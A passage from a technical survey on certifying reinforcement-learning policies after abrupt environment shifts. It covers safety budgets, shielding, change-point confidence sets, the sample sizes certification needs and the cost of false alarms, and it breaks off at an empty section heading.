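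Another inconsistency concerns rounds in which the learner used the baseline itself. The definition counts these rounds at the baseline's lower bound in the learner's total, but at its upper bound in the total the learner must reach. With α = 0.1 and B at 50%, the learner would have to run B more than 20,000 times before it could explore. The proof uses the upper bound in both places, so nine episodes of B are enough to allow one episode of an untested arm, as calculated above.

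### Experiments with a loose constraint

Mukherjee ran two simulations with six arms, including the baseline. Each lasted 8,000 rounds, with a change every 2,000 rounds. SGR and SLR had about as little regret as GLR-UCB and UCB-CPD, which detect changes but have no safety constraint. SGR and SLR also had less regret than both an algorithm that gradually discounts old data and a safe algorithm for stationary environments, which always chose the baseline. In a test based on real film ratings, with 30 films as the arms, SLR had the lowest regret.

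The two simulations used α = 0.7, which lets the learner lose 70% of the baseline's reward. In the running example, the minimum success rate would be 15%. A could stay at 30% forever without falling below it, and so could a policy that always chose y, at 23%. The simulation with local changes used a baseline with an average reward of 0.35, so an average of 0.105 was enough to meet the constraint.

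The experiments therefore show that a constraint adds little regret when it hardly restricts the learner. The results include regret but not how often each algorithm violated the constraint, so they don't show how much safety the budget provides. In a smaller test with different values of α, SLR's regret was high when α was close to zero, the setting that matters most for safety.

### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

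*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes ASASC-NS, a method that restricts a learner's actions whenever the environment is about to change faster than the learner can adapt.

1. A neural network summarises recent transitions as a list of numbers, the context.
2. A second network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the current and the forecast context is the adaptation demand.
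3. Training data show after which context changes the learner returned to an acceptable rate of safety violations. A high quantile of the sizes of these changes is the adaptation capacity.
4. If demand exceeds capacity, the method lowers the predicted risk that an action may have. A shield replaces any action above the limit with the least risky permitted one, or with a conservative fallback if none is permitted.
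5. Optionally, a penalty also lowers the reward for risky actions, so that the learner comes to avoid them.

The theory consists of two lemmas and a proposition, with proof sketches. Under the first lemma, if the environment depends smoothly on the context, a context change raises the probability of a violation by at most an unknown constant L times the size of the change. The second lemma follows almost directly from the definition of capacity. Under the proposition, replacing an action with one of lower predicted risk does not increase the predicted risk. This result depends on how accurate the predictions are, and Tomashevskiy presents none of the three as an unconditional safety guarantee.

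The experiments used a driving simulator in which a car merges onto a motorway while the traffic conditions switch. The learner trained for 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds per variant. The table shows the percentage of steps with a safety violation.

| Variant | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
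| Penalty only | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Shield only | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The shield seems to reduce violations, but the figures are weak evidence of how well the system recovers from a shift. Conditions switched with a probability of 0.5 at every step, so the "first 1,000 steps after a switch" contained about 500 further switches. This may be why the rates in the first and last columns are almost identical without a safety mechanism. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain other switches. Tomashevskiy also acknowledges that the experiments don't fully analyse how well the car performed its task, which matters because a shield can avoid many violations by making the car do very little.

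Two rows also contradict the paper's definitions. The first column is an average over many stretches of 1,000 steps, and the second is supposed to be the worst stretch of the same length. The worst can't be lower than the average, but it is in the rows for the penalty alone and the shield alone. Either the definitions or some of the numbers must be wrong.

The forecast is the main weakness when a shift is unannounced. If the record contains no sign that a sensor is about to fail, the forecast context will be close to the current one, demand will be low, and the method will not intervene. The method may help with changes that have warning signs, or with conditions that keep switching in a familiar pattern.

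### Adaptive safety constraints

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, which combines a rule about adaptation speed with two others. One adjusts safety limits to current and forecast conditions, for example by requiring a larger gap between cars in dense traffic. The other turns a total safety budget into a limit for each step. If the system may incur a total cost of 10 over the next 100 steps, the basic limit is 0.1 per step. The limit is lower if the forecast risk is high or adaptation looks too slow.

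Unlike Mukherjee's budget, this one does not depend on a baseline's performance, so a failing baseline would not relax it. The formal result, which follows from the construction, is that every action satisfies the current limits if at least one permitted action exists and the shield works correctly. Preventing accidents also depends on accurate detection and forecasts, and the paper warns that both may fail under abrupt or previously unseen changes.

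The main experiment used the same driving simulator, with 30 runs from ten random seeds.

| Method | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints eliminated 97% of the violations. LILAC+ eliminated about two thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints did. It also kept less clearance from other cars, which suggests it was cautious at the right times and not just more cautious overall.

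However, the detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test what happens between a hidden shift and its detection. It shows that adapting the limits can help once the change is known.

### Staying safe when every change is announced

Even a perfect alarm would not make learning safe. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study learners that are told about every change. They require a policy to perform well and stay within cost limits in the current regime. It must also stay within those limits in every regime it has already met, and perform nearly as well there as it did before.

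They built three simulated benchmarks. In the first, a running robot must stay below about 3.2 metres per second, and it loses or regains a leg every million steps. In the second, a four-legged robot faces similar damage and a speed limit. In the third, a robot arm must do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug, and the task changes every two million steps.

Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally failed to both satisfy the safety limits and retain what they had learned in earlier regimes. They tried two new algorithms based on elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. These only partly resolved the conflict. The evidence is empirical and provides no safety guarantee. The limits also apply on average, so a learner can satisfy them and still have violations while it adapts.

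This is a reason for operators not to let a learner overwrite a certified policy. Keeping a separate policy for each regime, as MBCD does, avoids forgetting, but the learner still has to cope with a new regime the first time it encounters one.

### More caution as suspicion grows

An ordinary alarm changes the policy all at once. The operator could instead become more cautious as evidence of a shift builds up. For example, the system might run B for ten episodes after any two failures in a row with A. While A is sound, this switch happens about once in 30 episodes of A and lowers the total by about 7.5 successes per 100 episodes overall. After A's success rate falls to 30%, the switch happens every three or four episodes of A.

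This may not reduce the harm, because a test that uses only A's returns needs about 12 episodes of A to raise the alarm, whether or not episodes of B come in between. The system still loses 2.4 successes relative to B, but over nearly 50 episodes instead of 12. Running B helps only if B's episodes also provide evidence about the shift. If the operator records actions as well as returns, B's occasional choices of y provide that evidence, and the loss falls from about 1.4 successes to 0.8. That reduction is small compared with what the rule loses while nothing has changed, so the rule makes sense only if failures after a shift are far more harmful than ordinary ones.

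*BAPR* (2026), short for "Bayesian amnesic piecewise-robust reinforcement learning", assumes that shifts belong to a known family of transformations, infers which one applies, and adjusts the actions of a single policy to match. Despite its name, it does not claim to estimate returns more conservatively after a change. Earlier development versions used Bayesian run-length detection and lower confidence bounds, but the current version uses neither. According to the paper, the method's belief about the current regime is not a calibrated probability, so an operator could not use it to calculate the risk of continuing with A.

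*ARCADE* (2025) instead makes a robot's model less certain after a suspected change. It multiplies the weight of old data by a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps everything and values near 0 are close to a full reset. The paper proves that the method keeps the model's uncertainty from staying falsely small after an abrupt change, but it does not prove a limit on unsafe outcomes.

Applying the same idea to A could make the system more cautious. Suppose the operator runs A only while the lower end of an approximate 95% interval for its success rate is above B's 50%. If A's success rate fell to 30% and the 900 old episodes kept their full weight, A would run for over 1,000 more episodes before failing this check. If a suspected shift cut the weight of the old episodes to 1%, they would count as nine, and a single further failure would trigger the switch to B. The same would happen if the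 suspicion were false, and A would then need fresh evidence before the operator could run it again.

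## What can be certified from the data left after an alarm?

After an alarm, a policy can return to service once it passes the safety test on episodes from the new regime. In the running example, the operator has only about a dozen such episodes when the alarm goes off. The operator doesn't know exactly when the shift came, so the sample may include episodes from the old regime. The sample is also biased against policy A, because the alarm went off just after A had failed unusually often. Even without these problems, a dozen episodes would be far too few, since Hoeffding's margin of error for 12 episodes is 0.39 at an error probability of 0.025.

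### Old episodes in the new sample

Suppose the operator tests A on 185 episodes, but 20 of them come from before the shift. The average success rate over all 185 is (20 × 0.8 + 165 × 0.3)/185 = 0.354, which is 0.054 higher than the true post-shift rate of 0.3. In general, the bias is the share of old episodes multiplied by the size of the shift.

Hoeffding's margin for 185 episodes is 0.100, and the bias is more than half of that. By a normal approximation, the chance that A's lower bound exceeds its true success rate rises from about 0.15% to about 8%, above the 2.5% the test allows. Even fewer old episodes would break the formal guarantee. With only four among the 185, the inequality guarantees only that the error probability is at most 5.3%.

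To be certified against policy B, A needs an average of about 70%, which would take 148 old episodes, so 20 wouldn't be enough. But if an operator tested A on its latest 185 episodes as soon as the alarm went off, 173 of them would be old. A's average would be 77%, and the operator would certify it again.

By comparison, dropping doubtful episodes widens the margin only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.106 when the 20 oldest are removed. An operator who knows roughly when the shift came should therefore err on the side of discarding too many episodes around that date.

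### Bias from the alarm itself

CUSUM dates the shift to the last time its statistic W was at zero. Estimating A's new success rate from the episodes since then gives too low a figure on average, about 19%, when A now succeeds in 30% of episodes. We can calculate this average by summing over all the sequences of outcomes that take W from zero to the threshold of 6.91. One true alarm in five comes after six straight failures, which gives an estimate of zero.

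The estimate is low because the record always stops just after a run of poor results. After a false alarm, the same calculation gives an average of about 21%, even though A still succeeds in 80% of episodes. The episodes that set off the alarm therefore look almost the same whether or not anything has changed.

An estimate that is too low only makes the test more conservative when an operator wants to re-certify A. It is dangerous when A is the safe policy that a new candidate has to match, because A's upper bound will be too low and the candidate will pass too easily. The bias shrinks as new data arrive, falling from 0.11 to about 0.007 if 12 of 185 episodes come from before the alarm.

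### Why no method can always date the shift

An operator who wants to keep some of the episodes from before the alarm needs a confidence set for the change-point, meaning a list of episodes that contains the true one with a stated probability. In their 2025 paper on inference after detection, Saha and Ramdas prove that this is impossible in the usual sense if the detector has a finite average run length (ARL). The argument is short:

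1. Let T be the change-point and τ the episode of the alarm. Suppose that some method picks a set from episodes 1 to τ, and that the set contains T with probability at least 1 − α, whatever T is.
2. The set can contain T only if the alarm comes in episode T or later.
3. Whether the alarm comes before T depends only on earlier episodes, which all belong to the old regime. So even if nothing ever changes, the alarm must hold off until episode T with probability at least 1 − α.
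4. This is true for every T, however large. With probability at least 1 − α, the detector therefore never raises a false alarm, and its ARL is infinite.

With an ARL of 1,000, the detector has a 59% chance of raising a false alarm in the first 900 episodes. If the shift occurs in episode 901, any set of candidate shift times computed from the record can therefore include episode 901 with probability at most 41%.

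Saha and Ramdas therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, which counts only the runs in which the alarm is true:

Pr( T is in the set | τ ≥ T ) ≥ 1 − α.

In one of their simulations, with a shift at the 500th observation, the sets contained the change-point in 90% of runs with a true alarm but in only 55% of all runs. An operator with a single alarm can't tell from the set whether the alarm is true. But if the probability of false alarm (PFA) is at most δ, the set contains the change-point with probability at least 1 − α − δ over all runs.

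### Testing each possible change-point

To build the set, Saha and Ramdas test every episode t up to the alarm as a possible change-point and keep those that the test doesn't reject. Two kinds of evidence count against t:

- If t is too early, the episodes just after it still look like the old regime. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of old to new from t onwards and takes the highest value that the product reaches.
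- If t is too late, the episodes just before it already look like the new regime. The test multiplies the ratios of new to old from t − 1 backwards, and again takes the highest value.

The test rejects t if either value reaches 2/(α·r), where r is the probability that the detector gets to episode t without a false alarm. The factor of 2 accounts for the two ways to err. The guarantee covers only a fraction r of all runs, so to err in at most a fraction α of those, the test may err in at most α·r of all runs. The operator can estimate r by running the detector on simulated data from the old regime.

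Suppose the shift comes in episode 901 and A's next ten outcomes are those in the earlier table for CUSUM, which raised the alarm in episode 910. Suppose also that A's last two failures before the shift were in episodes 891 and 896. This CUSUM reaches episode 900 without a false alarm about 84% of the time, so the test's rejection threshold for a 95% set is 2/(0.05 × 0.84), or about 48.

| Possible change-point | Evidence that it is too early | Evidence that it is too late | In the set |
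|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 103 | 0.5 | no |
| 895 | 39 | 0.4 | yes |
| 896 | 14 | 0.4 | yes |
| 897 | 51 | 3.5 | no |
| 898 | 19 | 1.3 | yes |
| 901 (true) | 0.3 | 0.4 | yes |
| 903 | 2.7 | 12 | yes |
| 905 | 0.3 | 16 | yes |
| 906 | 0.8 | 56 | no |
| 907 | 2.7 | 197 | no |

The set contains episodes 895, 896 and 898 to 905. It excludes 897 because that episode began a run of four successes, which would be unlikely in the new regime. For dates from 902 onwards, the evidence that the date is too late is the exponential of W in the previous episode, so the operator has already computed it.

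This example assumes that the operator knows both success rates. Otherwise, the method needs a range for each regime, and the ranges must not overlap. Saha and Ramdas demonstrate this on a stream of film reviews that changed from 75% to 25% positive at the 500th review. They assumed only that the positive share was above 60% before the change and below 40% after it, and their method raised the alarm at the 534th review. When the old regime is uncertain, its range must also contain a worst case, where false alarms come soonest. For A, that is the lowest success rate the operator still counts as normal.

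The table shows results for a normal distribution whose mean rose by one standard deviation, from 0 to 1, at the 500th observation. Each row averages 500 runs and counts only true alarms.

| What the method knows | Target coverage | Coverage | Average size of the set | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means | 90% | 94% | 12 | 13 |
| Old mean exactly, new mean at least 0.75 | 92.5% | 97% | 16 | 14 |
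| Old mean at most 0.25, new mean at least 0.75 | 90% | 98% | 24 | 24 |

The sets contain the change-point more often than guaranteed, so they are wider than necessary. Another version replaces the fixed threshold with one computed from simulated records that have a shift at t. When both means were known, it cut the average set size from 12 to 9, with 91% coverage. It can also handle outcomes that depend on earlier ones if the operator can simulate the dependence. Wu's older method is specific to CUSUM and relies on approximations for long records. With a 90% target, its sets contained the change-point in only 77% to 84% of runs.

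The sets get wider if the detector runs for a long time before the shift, because r shrinks and the threshold rises. With the same CUSUM threshold, the average set size grew from 13 for a shift at the 500th observation to 22 for one at the 20,000th.

### What the record shows about the new success rate

In the worked example, the latest possible change-point is episode 905, so the operator can be fairly confident that episodes 905 to 910 belong to the new regime, and might want to estimate A's success rate from them. Saha and Ramdas warn that an ordinary confidence interval from such a stretch isn't valid, because the data determine where the stretch starts and ends. A succeeded in one of these six episodes, and the resulting estimate of 17% is again too low.

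Their solution has three steps:

1. For every t in the set, take all the episodes from t up to the alarm.
2. Compute an interval from these episodes with a confidence sequence, which remains valid when the data decide when to stop. Its error probability is η·r, where the user chooses η.
3. Combine the intervals for all t into one.

If the alarm is true, the combined interval contains the new success rate with probability at least 1 − α − η. The combined interval includes the interval for every change-point in the set, so it can miss the new rate only if the set omits the true change-point or the interval for that change-point misses the rate.

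The result is almost useless for A. With α = η = 0.05 and a simple confidence sequence that divides Hoeffding's error probability among all sample sizes, the combined interval runs from 0 to 0.98. Sharper confidence sequences would narrow it, but not enough to certify anything.

Saha and Ramdas's simulations show the same problem. When a mean rose from −0.25 to 0.25, the intervals for the new mean were about 1.5 wide on average, three times the size of the shift. They contained the true mean in 99% of runs, although the target was 85%. Wu's method, which subtracts an estimate of the bias that the alarm causes, gave intervals a third as wide, but they contained the mean in only 77% to 78% of runs. Assuming that the new mean was at least 0.75 gave intervals that looked more informative, such as 0.76 to 2.13 for a true mean of 1, but the lower end comes almost entirely from that assumption.

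### Dating the shift without a model of the returns

In June 2026, *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removed the need for ranges. Its method assumes only that observations are exchangeable within each regime, meaning their order carries no information.

For each possible change-point t, the method ranks every later observation among all those since t, and scales the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If t is the true change-point, p is equally likely to take any value. A gambler bets against this, with each unit staked paying

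1 + λ(p − 0.5),

where λ is between −1 and 1 and adapts to past results. If t is too early, the first observations come from the old regime and later ones rank unusually high or low among them, so the gambler gets richer. The method drops t when the gambler's wealth exceeds 1/(α·r). A second gambler works backwards from t − 1 to find dates that are too late.

The operator must be able to estimate r without knowing the old distribution. This is possible for detectors that use only ranks, because their false alarms are equally frequent for every distribution. For other detectors, Saha and Ramdas suggest using a separate historical sample from the old regime or a known limit on the probability of a false alarm.

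Each bet can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1.5, so the method needs a longer record after the shift. For A's fall from 80% to 30%, ruling out a date long before the shift at the 5% level takes about 16 new episodes, even with the best choice of λ. With a dozen new episodes, the set would typically reach back to the beginning of the record.

The simulations used detectors with high thresholds and long delays. For a shift of one standard deviation at the 500th observation, the average delay was 67 observations, and the confidence set for the time of the shift had 26 members on average. For a shift of two standard deviations, the average delay was 40 and the average set size was 11. The set sizes are averaged only over runs with a delay of at least 31. Coverage was 96% for the smaller shift and 93% for the larger, with a target of 90%. In a test with images of handwritten digits,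 the share of sevens rose from 20% to 80% at the 400th image, and the set ran from 396 to 407. The ranking used the outputs of a classifier trained to tell threes from sevens. A record of only successes and failures carries less information because it has many ties.

One-sided sets can certify observations from before the change. In a test based on wine data, a bottling line switched from white to red at the 400th bottle. The set showed with 90% confidence that the first 386 bottles were white, so a winery could release them. Saha and Ramdas also suggest retraining a system on the observations after the latest possible change-point. This is reasonable for training, but for the reason given above, those observations are still not a fair sample for a safety test.

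### Using only fresh episodes

The operator could instead discard everything up to the alarm and test only what comes afterwards. If the alarm is true and nothing else changes, every later episode belongs to the new regime. The stopping rule depends only on the discarded episodes, so a run of failures before the alarm can't bias the new sample. The operator can then apply an ordinary safety test unchanged.

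This also works if the alarm is false. The fresh episodes then come from the old regime, which is still in force, so the test result applies to the current environment. However, a shift while the new sample is being collected would contaminate it, so the change-point test must keep running.

After a large shift, discarding a dozen episodes delays a sample of 185 by only about 6%. A tuned CUSUM takes about 190 episodes to detect a fall from 80% to 75%, so the operator would discard roughly as many episodes as the new sample needs. Estimating when the shift happened could then save time, although a shift this small would be less urgent.

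A learner can still use the discarded episodes around the alarm, or even the whole old record, to search for a candidate policy, because only the test data have to be clean. If these data lead to a bad candidate, it will probably fail the test, which wastes time but doesn't compromise the guarantee.

Fresh data therefore seem to be the better default for re-certification. A confidence set for the change-point is more useful for finding out what broke or which past decisions need checking.

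### How many fresh episodes a certificate needs

Suppose the learner proposes a candidate that succeeds in 70% of episodes in the new regime, while B succeeds in 50%. (No policy in the two-action task does this well after the shift, so the candidate must use some further action.) In the standard test, each policy's bound may then be 0.1 away from its estimate. With an error probability of 0.025 for each bound, Hoeffding's inequality requires

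n = ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 185

episodes of each policy.

This assumes that the estimates exactly equal the true success rates. In practice, the gap between the estimates will be smaller than the true gap about half the time, so the candidate has only about a 50% chance of passing. The table also shows the sample sizes for a 90% chance, using a normal approximation for the variation in the estimates.

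| Test | Episodes of each policy if estimates equal true values | Episodes of each policy for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hoeffding bounds | 185 | 320 |
| Two exact binomial intervals | 100 | 200 |
| One Hoeffding bound on the difference | 75 | 170 |
| Normal approximation for the difference | 31 | 100 |
| Two confidence sequences | 230 | 380 |

Exact binomial intervals rely on each outcome being a success or a failure, and on the success rate being constant within a regime. A single bound on the difference between the candidate and B works for any bounded returns. It helps because we only need to determine whether the candidate is better than B, and because errors in the two estimates partly cancel. The normal approximation needs the fewest episodes, but its 5% error rate is only approximate.

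All except the last row require the operator to fix the sample size in advance. Checking after every episode and stopping at the first pass would raise the error probability. If the operator plans five checks and divides the error probability equally among them, the two Hoeffding bounds need 265 episodes instead of 185. A confidence sequence allows a check after every episode. One tuned to be tightest at around this sample size needs about 230, and the operator can stop earlier if the candidate turns out to be better than expected. That is a modest price when nobody knows the candidate's success rate beforehand. (A system that issues many certificates must also divide its error probability among them, as the next section explains.)

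The required number of episodes grows as the inverse square of the difference between the policies' success rates. The policy that always chooses x succeeds about 57% of the time after the shift, and certifying it would take about 670 episodes of each policy, even with the single bound on the difference.

### When only the trusted policy may run

An operator who may not run the candidate has to run B and reweight its episodes. If the weights go up to 5, a weighted return can range from 0 to 5, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 25 times as many episodes for the same margin as it would for unweighted returns between 0 and 1. The operator needs about 4,600 episodes of B to get the candidate's bound within 0.1 of its estimate.

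The whole test can pass sooner than that. B's returns are not weighted, so B's margin is a fifth of the candidate's at any sample size. After about 1,660 episodes, the candidate's margin is 0.167 and B's is 0.033, which add up to the difference of 0.2. A single bound on the difference needs only about 940 episodes. In that bound, each success counts as its weight minus 1, which lies between −1 and 4.

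A normal approximation would need at most about 170 episodes of B, again if the estimate equals the true difference. But a few heavily weighted successes may determine the result, and in such small samples the approximation can be badly wrong. The gap between 170 and 940 arises mostly from requiring a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

A false alarm causes the same kind of wait. If the operator switches to B and certifies A again using only fresh episodes from B, this takes about 235 episodes with the single bound and just over 500 with separate bounds. During that time, the system has about 70 fewer successes than it would have with A.

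After a true shift, the operator can certify a candidate only if the new regime lasts long enough to supply the sample. If the environment changes every 500 episodes and the candidate needs 940 episodes of B, the sample will always span more than one regime, so the operator can never certify the candidate this way.

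## What guarantee can the whole cycle carry?

A safety-checked learner designed for abrupt shifts runs a certified policy, detects a shift, switches to a fallback policy, collects new data and certifies again. With high probability, this cycle can confine unsafe episodes to a short window after each shift, but only under a long list of assumptions. It can't make every episode safe. In the running example, waiting for the new certificate reduces performance far more than the delay in detecting the shift.

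### No test can protect the first episode

Suppose 900 episodes have passed and the learner must choose between policies A and B for episode 901. A is better if the environment stays the same, but B is better if an unannounced shift occurs just before episode 901.

1. The first 900 episodes have the same distribution in both worlds.
2. The learner's choice depends only on those episodes, and perhaps on random numbers of its own. It therefore chooses A with the same probability, p, in both worlds.
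3. In the second world, choosing A violates the safe-policy guarantee. To do so at most 5% of the time, the learner needs p to be at most 0.05.
4. So p is at most 0.05 in the first world too, where A is the better policy.

A shift could come before any episode, so the same limit applies to all of them. The learner could use A in only one episode out of 20, so it would succeed in at most 51.5% of episodes before the shift instead of 80%. A longer record wouldn't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

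The only solution is a policy that does at least as well as B both before and after the shift. In the two-action task, a policy that chooses x with probability q succeeds at a rate of 0.9 − 0.5q before the shift and about 0.23 + 0.33q after it. B has q = 0.8, which gives a success rate of about 50% in both cases. Raising q lowers the rate before the shift, and lowering q lowers the rate after it, so only B qualifies.

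Protection also builds up slowly after the first episode. A failure of A is 3.5 times as likely after the shift as before, and a success is less likely. Any event that depends only on the returns of three new episodes is therefore at most 3.5³, or about 43, times as likely after the shift. If a learner that uses only returns abandons A within three episodes 1% of the time when nothing has changed, it does so at most 43% of the time after the shift.

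Some shifts stay invisible for much longer. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls a change "dormant" if the policy in use never reaches the states and actions that it affects. The record then has the same distribution with and without the change, however long the record gets. For example, if x's success rate rose to 99%, B would succeed in 97% of episodes. Policy C, which always chooses y, would stay at 90% indefinitely, with no sign that it had become worse than B.

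### What the operator can promise

Three weaker promises are possible:

- The policy in use is at least as good as B, except within d episodes after a shift.
- Each shift causes at most a stated number of unsafe episodes, with a stated probability. For A's fall to 30%, a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 raises the alarm within 30 episodes at least 95% of the time, and within 40 episodes more than 99% of the time.
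- The total reward stays above a fraction of what B would have earned, as in Mukherjee's safety budget. As before, good results from before a shift can then offset many bad episodes after it.

The second promise seems the most useful, since the operator can work out how much harm 40 bad episodes might do. None of the three promises limits the harm in a single episode. Tomashevskiy concludes that when conditions change faster than a learner can adapt, unsafe behaviour may be unavoidable without additional protection. If one bad episode could kill someone, the operator needs a shield that blocks dangerous actions, or a policy that is safe in every plausible regime.

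### Adding up the ways to fail

Suppose the environment shifts K times. Let β be the probability that the alarm takes more than d episodes after a given shift, or never comes. Let αⱼ be the error probability of the jth safety test. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the errors are related. The probability that the system ever uses a policy worse than B outside the delay windows is therefore at most

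Kβ + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

With three shifts like A's, windows of 40 episodes and a total of 0.05 for the safety tests, the bound is about 7%. False alarms do not add to it, because they lead to B, and the bound only concerns doing worse than B.

A new shift during re-certification would mix two regimes in one sample, so the change-point test must keep running while B is in use, and any alarm restarts the sample. Once the sample is complete, the operator waits d more episodes before deploying the candidate. By then, the test should have detected any shift that occurred during sampling, and β already covers the cases in which it hasn't. If a shift occurs during the wait, the candidate may start in the wrong regime, but only within the delay window.

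B's returns are not enough for this test, because B succeeds in 50% of episodes both before and after a shift like the first one. If the operator also records B's actions, the delay formula gives a delay of about 23 episodes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues use a similar sum in their proof for DARLING. They divide late detection into three errors: too few probes before the change, too few after it, and a test that misses the change despite enough probes. An error in their proof only adds to the total regret, whereas here it can leave a policy worse than B in use.

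The bound depends on the following assumptions:

- The environment is stationary between shifts, and episodes within a regime are independent.
- Shifts do not depend on what the system does. Alami and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Chandak and colleagues also require it. It would fail if fraudsters changed tactics whenever a new fraud filter went live, because B's record would then describe a world that ends at deployment.
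- Any shift that makes the policy in use worse than B shows up in the monitored data, and is large enough to raise the alarm within d episodes with probability 1 − β.
- Each regime lasts long enough for the change-point test to learn what is normal in it.
- The safety test uses only episodes from after the alarm. If the operator keeps earlier episodes because a confidence set for the change-point suggests they are new, the set's error probability adds to the sum. Saha and Ramdas guarantee coverage only when the alarm is true, but that is enough here, because after a false alarm there is no earlier regime to contaminate the sample. (The bias from the alarm itself would need a separate correction.)
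- The operator knows B's action probabilities, and B sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take.

The third assumption is hardest to satisfy for a policy that is only slightly better than B. As long as B stays at 50%, A must fall by at least 30 percentage points to become worse than B. By the delay formula, a fall that large takes at most about 31 episodes to detect. The policy that always chooses x after the shift succeeds in 57% of episodes, and a fall to 50% would take about 770 episodes to detect. The loss per episode would be small at first, but the guarantee would not cover hundreds of episodes after every shift.

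### Dividing α among certificates

Instead of using the same error probability every time, the operator can give the jth safety test an error probability of

αⱼ = α / (j(j + 1)).

Since 1/(j(j + 1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the total never exceeds α, however many tests are run. The count must include failed tests, because each one is another chance to pass a bad policy.

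The table shows how many episodes this requires when the operator can run both policies and each policy's Hoeffding margin must be 0.1. With an undivided α of 0.05, the operator needs 185 episodes of each policy.

| Test | Error probability | Episodes of each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 220 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 275 |
| 3rd | 0.0042 | 309 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 420 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 646 |

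The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so a guarantee for the system's whole life is practical. An operator who knows there will be at most ten tests can instead give each one a tenth of α, which requires 300 episodes of each policy per test.

### One shift from start to finish

Suppose the shift comes in episode 901 and the learner's new candidate succeeds in 70% of episodes. The operator is not allowed to run the candidate before certifying it, so they reweight 4,600 episodes of B.

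| Episodes | Policy in use | Success rate | Expected successes relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 900 | A | 80% | +270 |
| 901 to 912 | A, before the alarm | 30% | −2.4 |
| 913 to 5,512 | B, during re-certification | 50% | 0 |
| 5,513 onwards | new candidate | 70% | +0.2 per episode |

The sample size of 4,600 from the last section assumes that α is not divided among tests. A's certificate was the first test and this is the second, so dividing α widens the margins to 0.122 for the candidate and 0.024 for B. They add up to less than the difference of 0.2, so the candidate should still pass. If the estimates match the true success rates, the same sample would be enough up to the 25th test.

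The delay before the alarm loses 4.8 successes compared with running the candidate from the first episode of the new regime, and the wait for the certificate loses 920. Halving the delay before the alarm would barely change the total. With the last section's single bound on the difference and an undivided α, certification requires only about 940 episodes, which reduces the loss during the wait to 188 successes.

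After re-certification, the system is slower to detect the next shift because the operator knows only that the candidate succeeds in at least about 58% of episodes. A test that uses this figure as its limit would take more than 40 episodes to detect a fall to 30%, compared with 12 for A.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm sends the system back to the fallback, B, and starts another re-certification. With an average run length (ARL) of 1,000, A runs for 1,000 episodes on average before a false alarm, and 4,600 episodes of B follow. The system therefore spends 4,600 of every 5,600 episodes, or 82%, on B even though the environment hasn't changed. With an ARL of 100,000, the share is about 4%.

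Even the 82% is too optimistic, because it assumes no false alarms during re-certification. If each alarm restarts the sample, the operator has to wait for 4,600 consecutive episodes without one. With an ARL of 1,000, this takes about 98,000 episodes on average. If false alarms are equally likely at any time, the share of time on the fallback is

1 − e^(−n/ARL),

where n is the number of episodes a certificate needs.

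| Episodes per certificate | ARL 1,000, no alarms during re-certification | ARL 1,000, alarms restart the sample | ARL 100,000, alarms restart the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 19% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 940 | 48% | 61% | 0.9% |
| 4,600 | 82% | 99% | 4.5% |

The first row applies if the operator retests A with a single bound on its difference from B. This test is quick because A is much better than B.

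Raising the ARL from 1,000 to 100,000 lengthens the detection delay by about eight episodes, which loses 1.6 successes per true shift relative to B. Even under the optimistic assumption behind the 82% figure, the higher ARL gains about 0.23 successes per episode while the environment is stable. An ARL that looks reasonable for a change-point test alone can therefore be far too low for the whole cycle. It should be many times the number of episodes a certificate needs.

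### How far apart must shifts be?

Suppose that shifts come every G episodes. In each regime, the old policy loses ℓ successes per episode relative to B for d episodes, the system then runs B for n episodes, and the new policy gains g per episode until the next shift. The cycle earns more than running B throughout if

g(G − d − n) > ℓd, or G > n + d(1 + ℓ/g).

With d = 12 and ℓ = g = 0.2, shifts must be at least n + 24 episodes apart for the cycle to break even, which is 4,624 episodes with the larger sample and 964 with the single bound. With the larger sample, getting 90% of the benefit of having the candidate all the time requires about 46,000 episodes between shifts.

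Real shifts rarely come at regular intervals. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) uses a model with random change-points to avoid strict assumptions about the gaps between them. If shifts are equally likely at any time and come every M episodes on average, the fraction of time the system runs a newly certified policy is e^(−(n + d)/M), ignoring false alarms. With n = 4,600, this is 63% for M = 10,000 but only 1% for M = 1,000. At M = 1,000 the learner would hardly ever finish a certificate, so the operator might as well turn it off and run B.

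If the operator is allowed to run the candidate policy during the test, re-certification takes a few hundred episodes instead of thousands. But the policy is then in use before anyone has certified it, and the guarantee doesn't cover those episodes.

### Has anyone proved such a guarantee?

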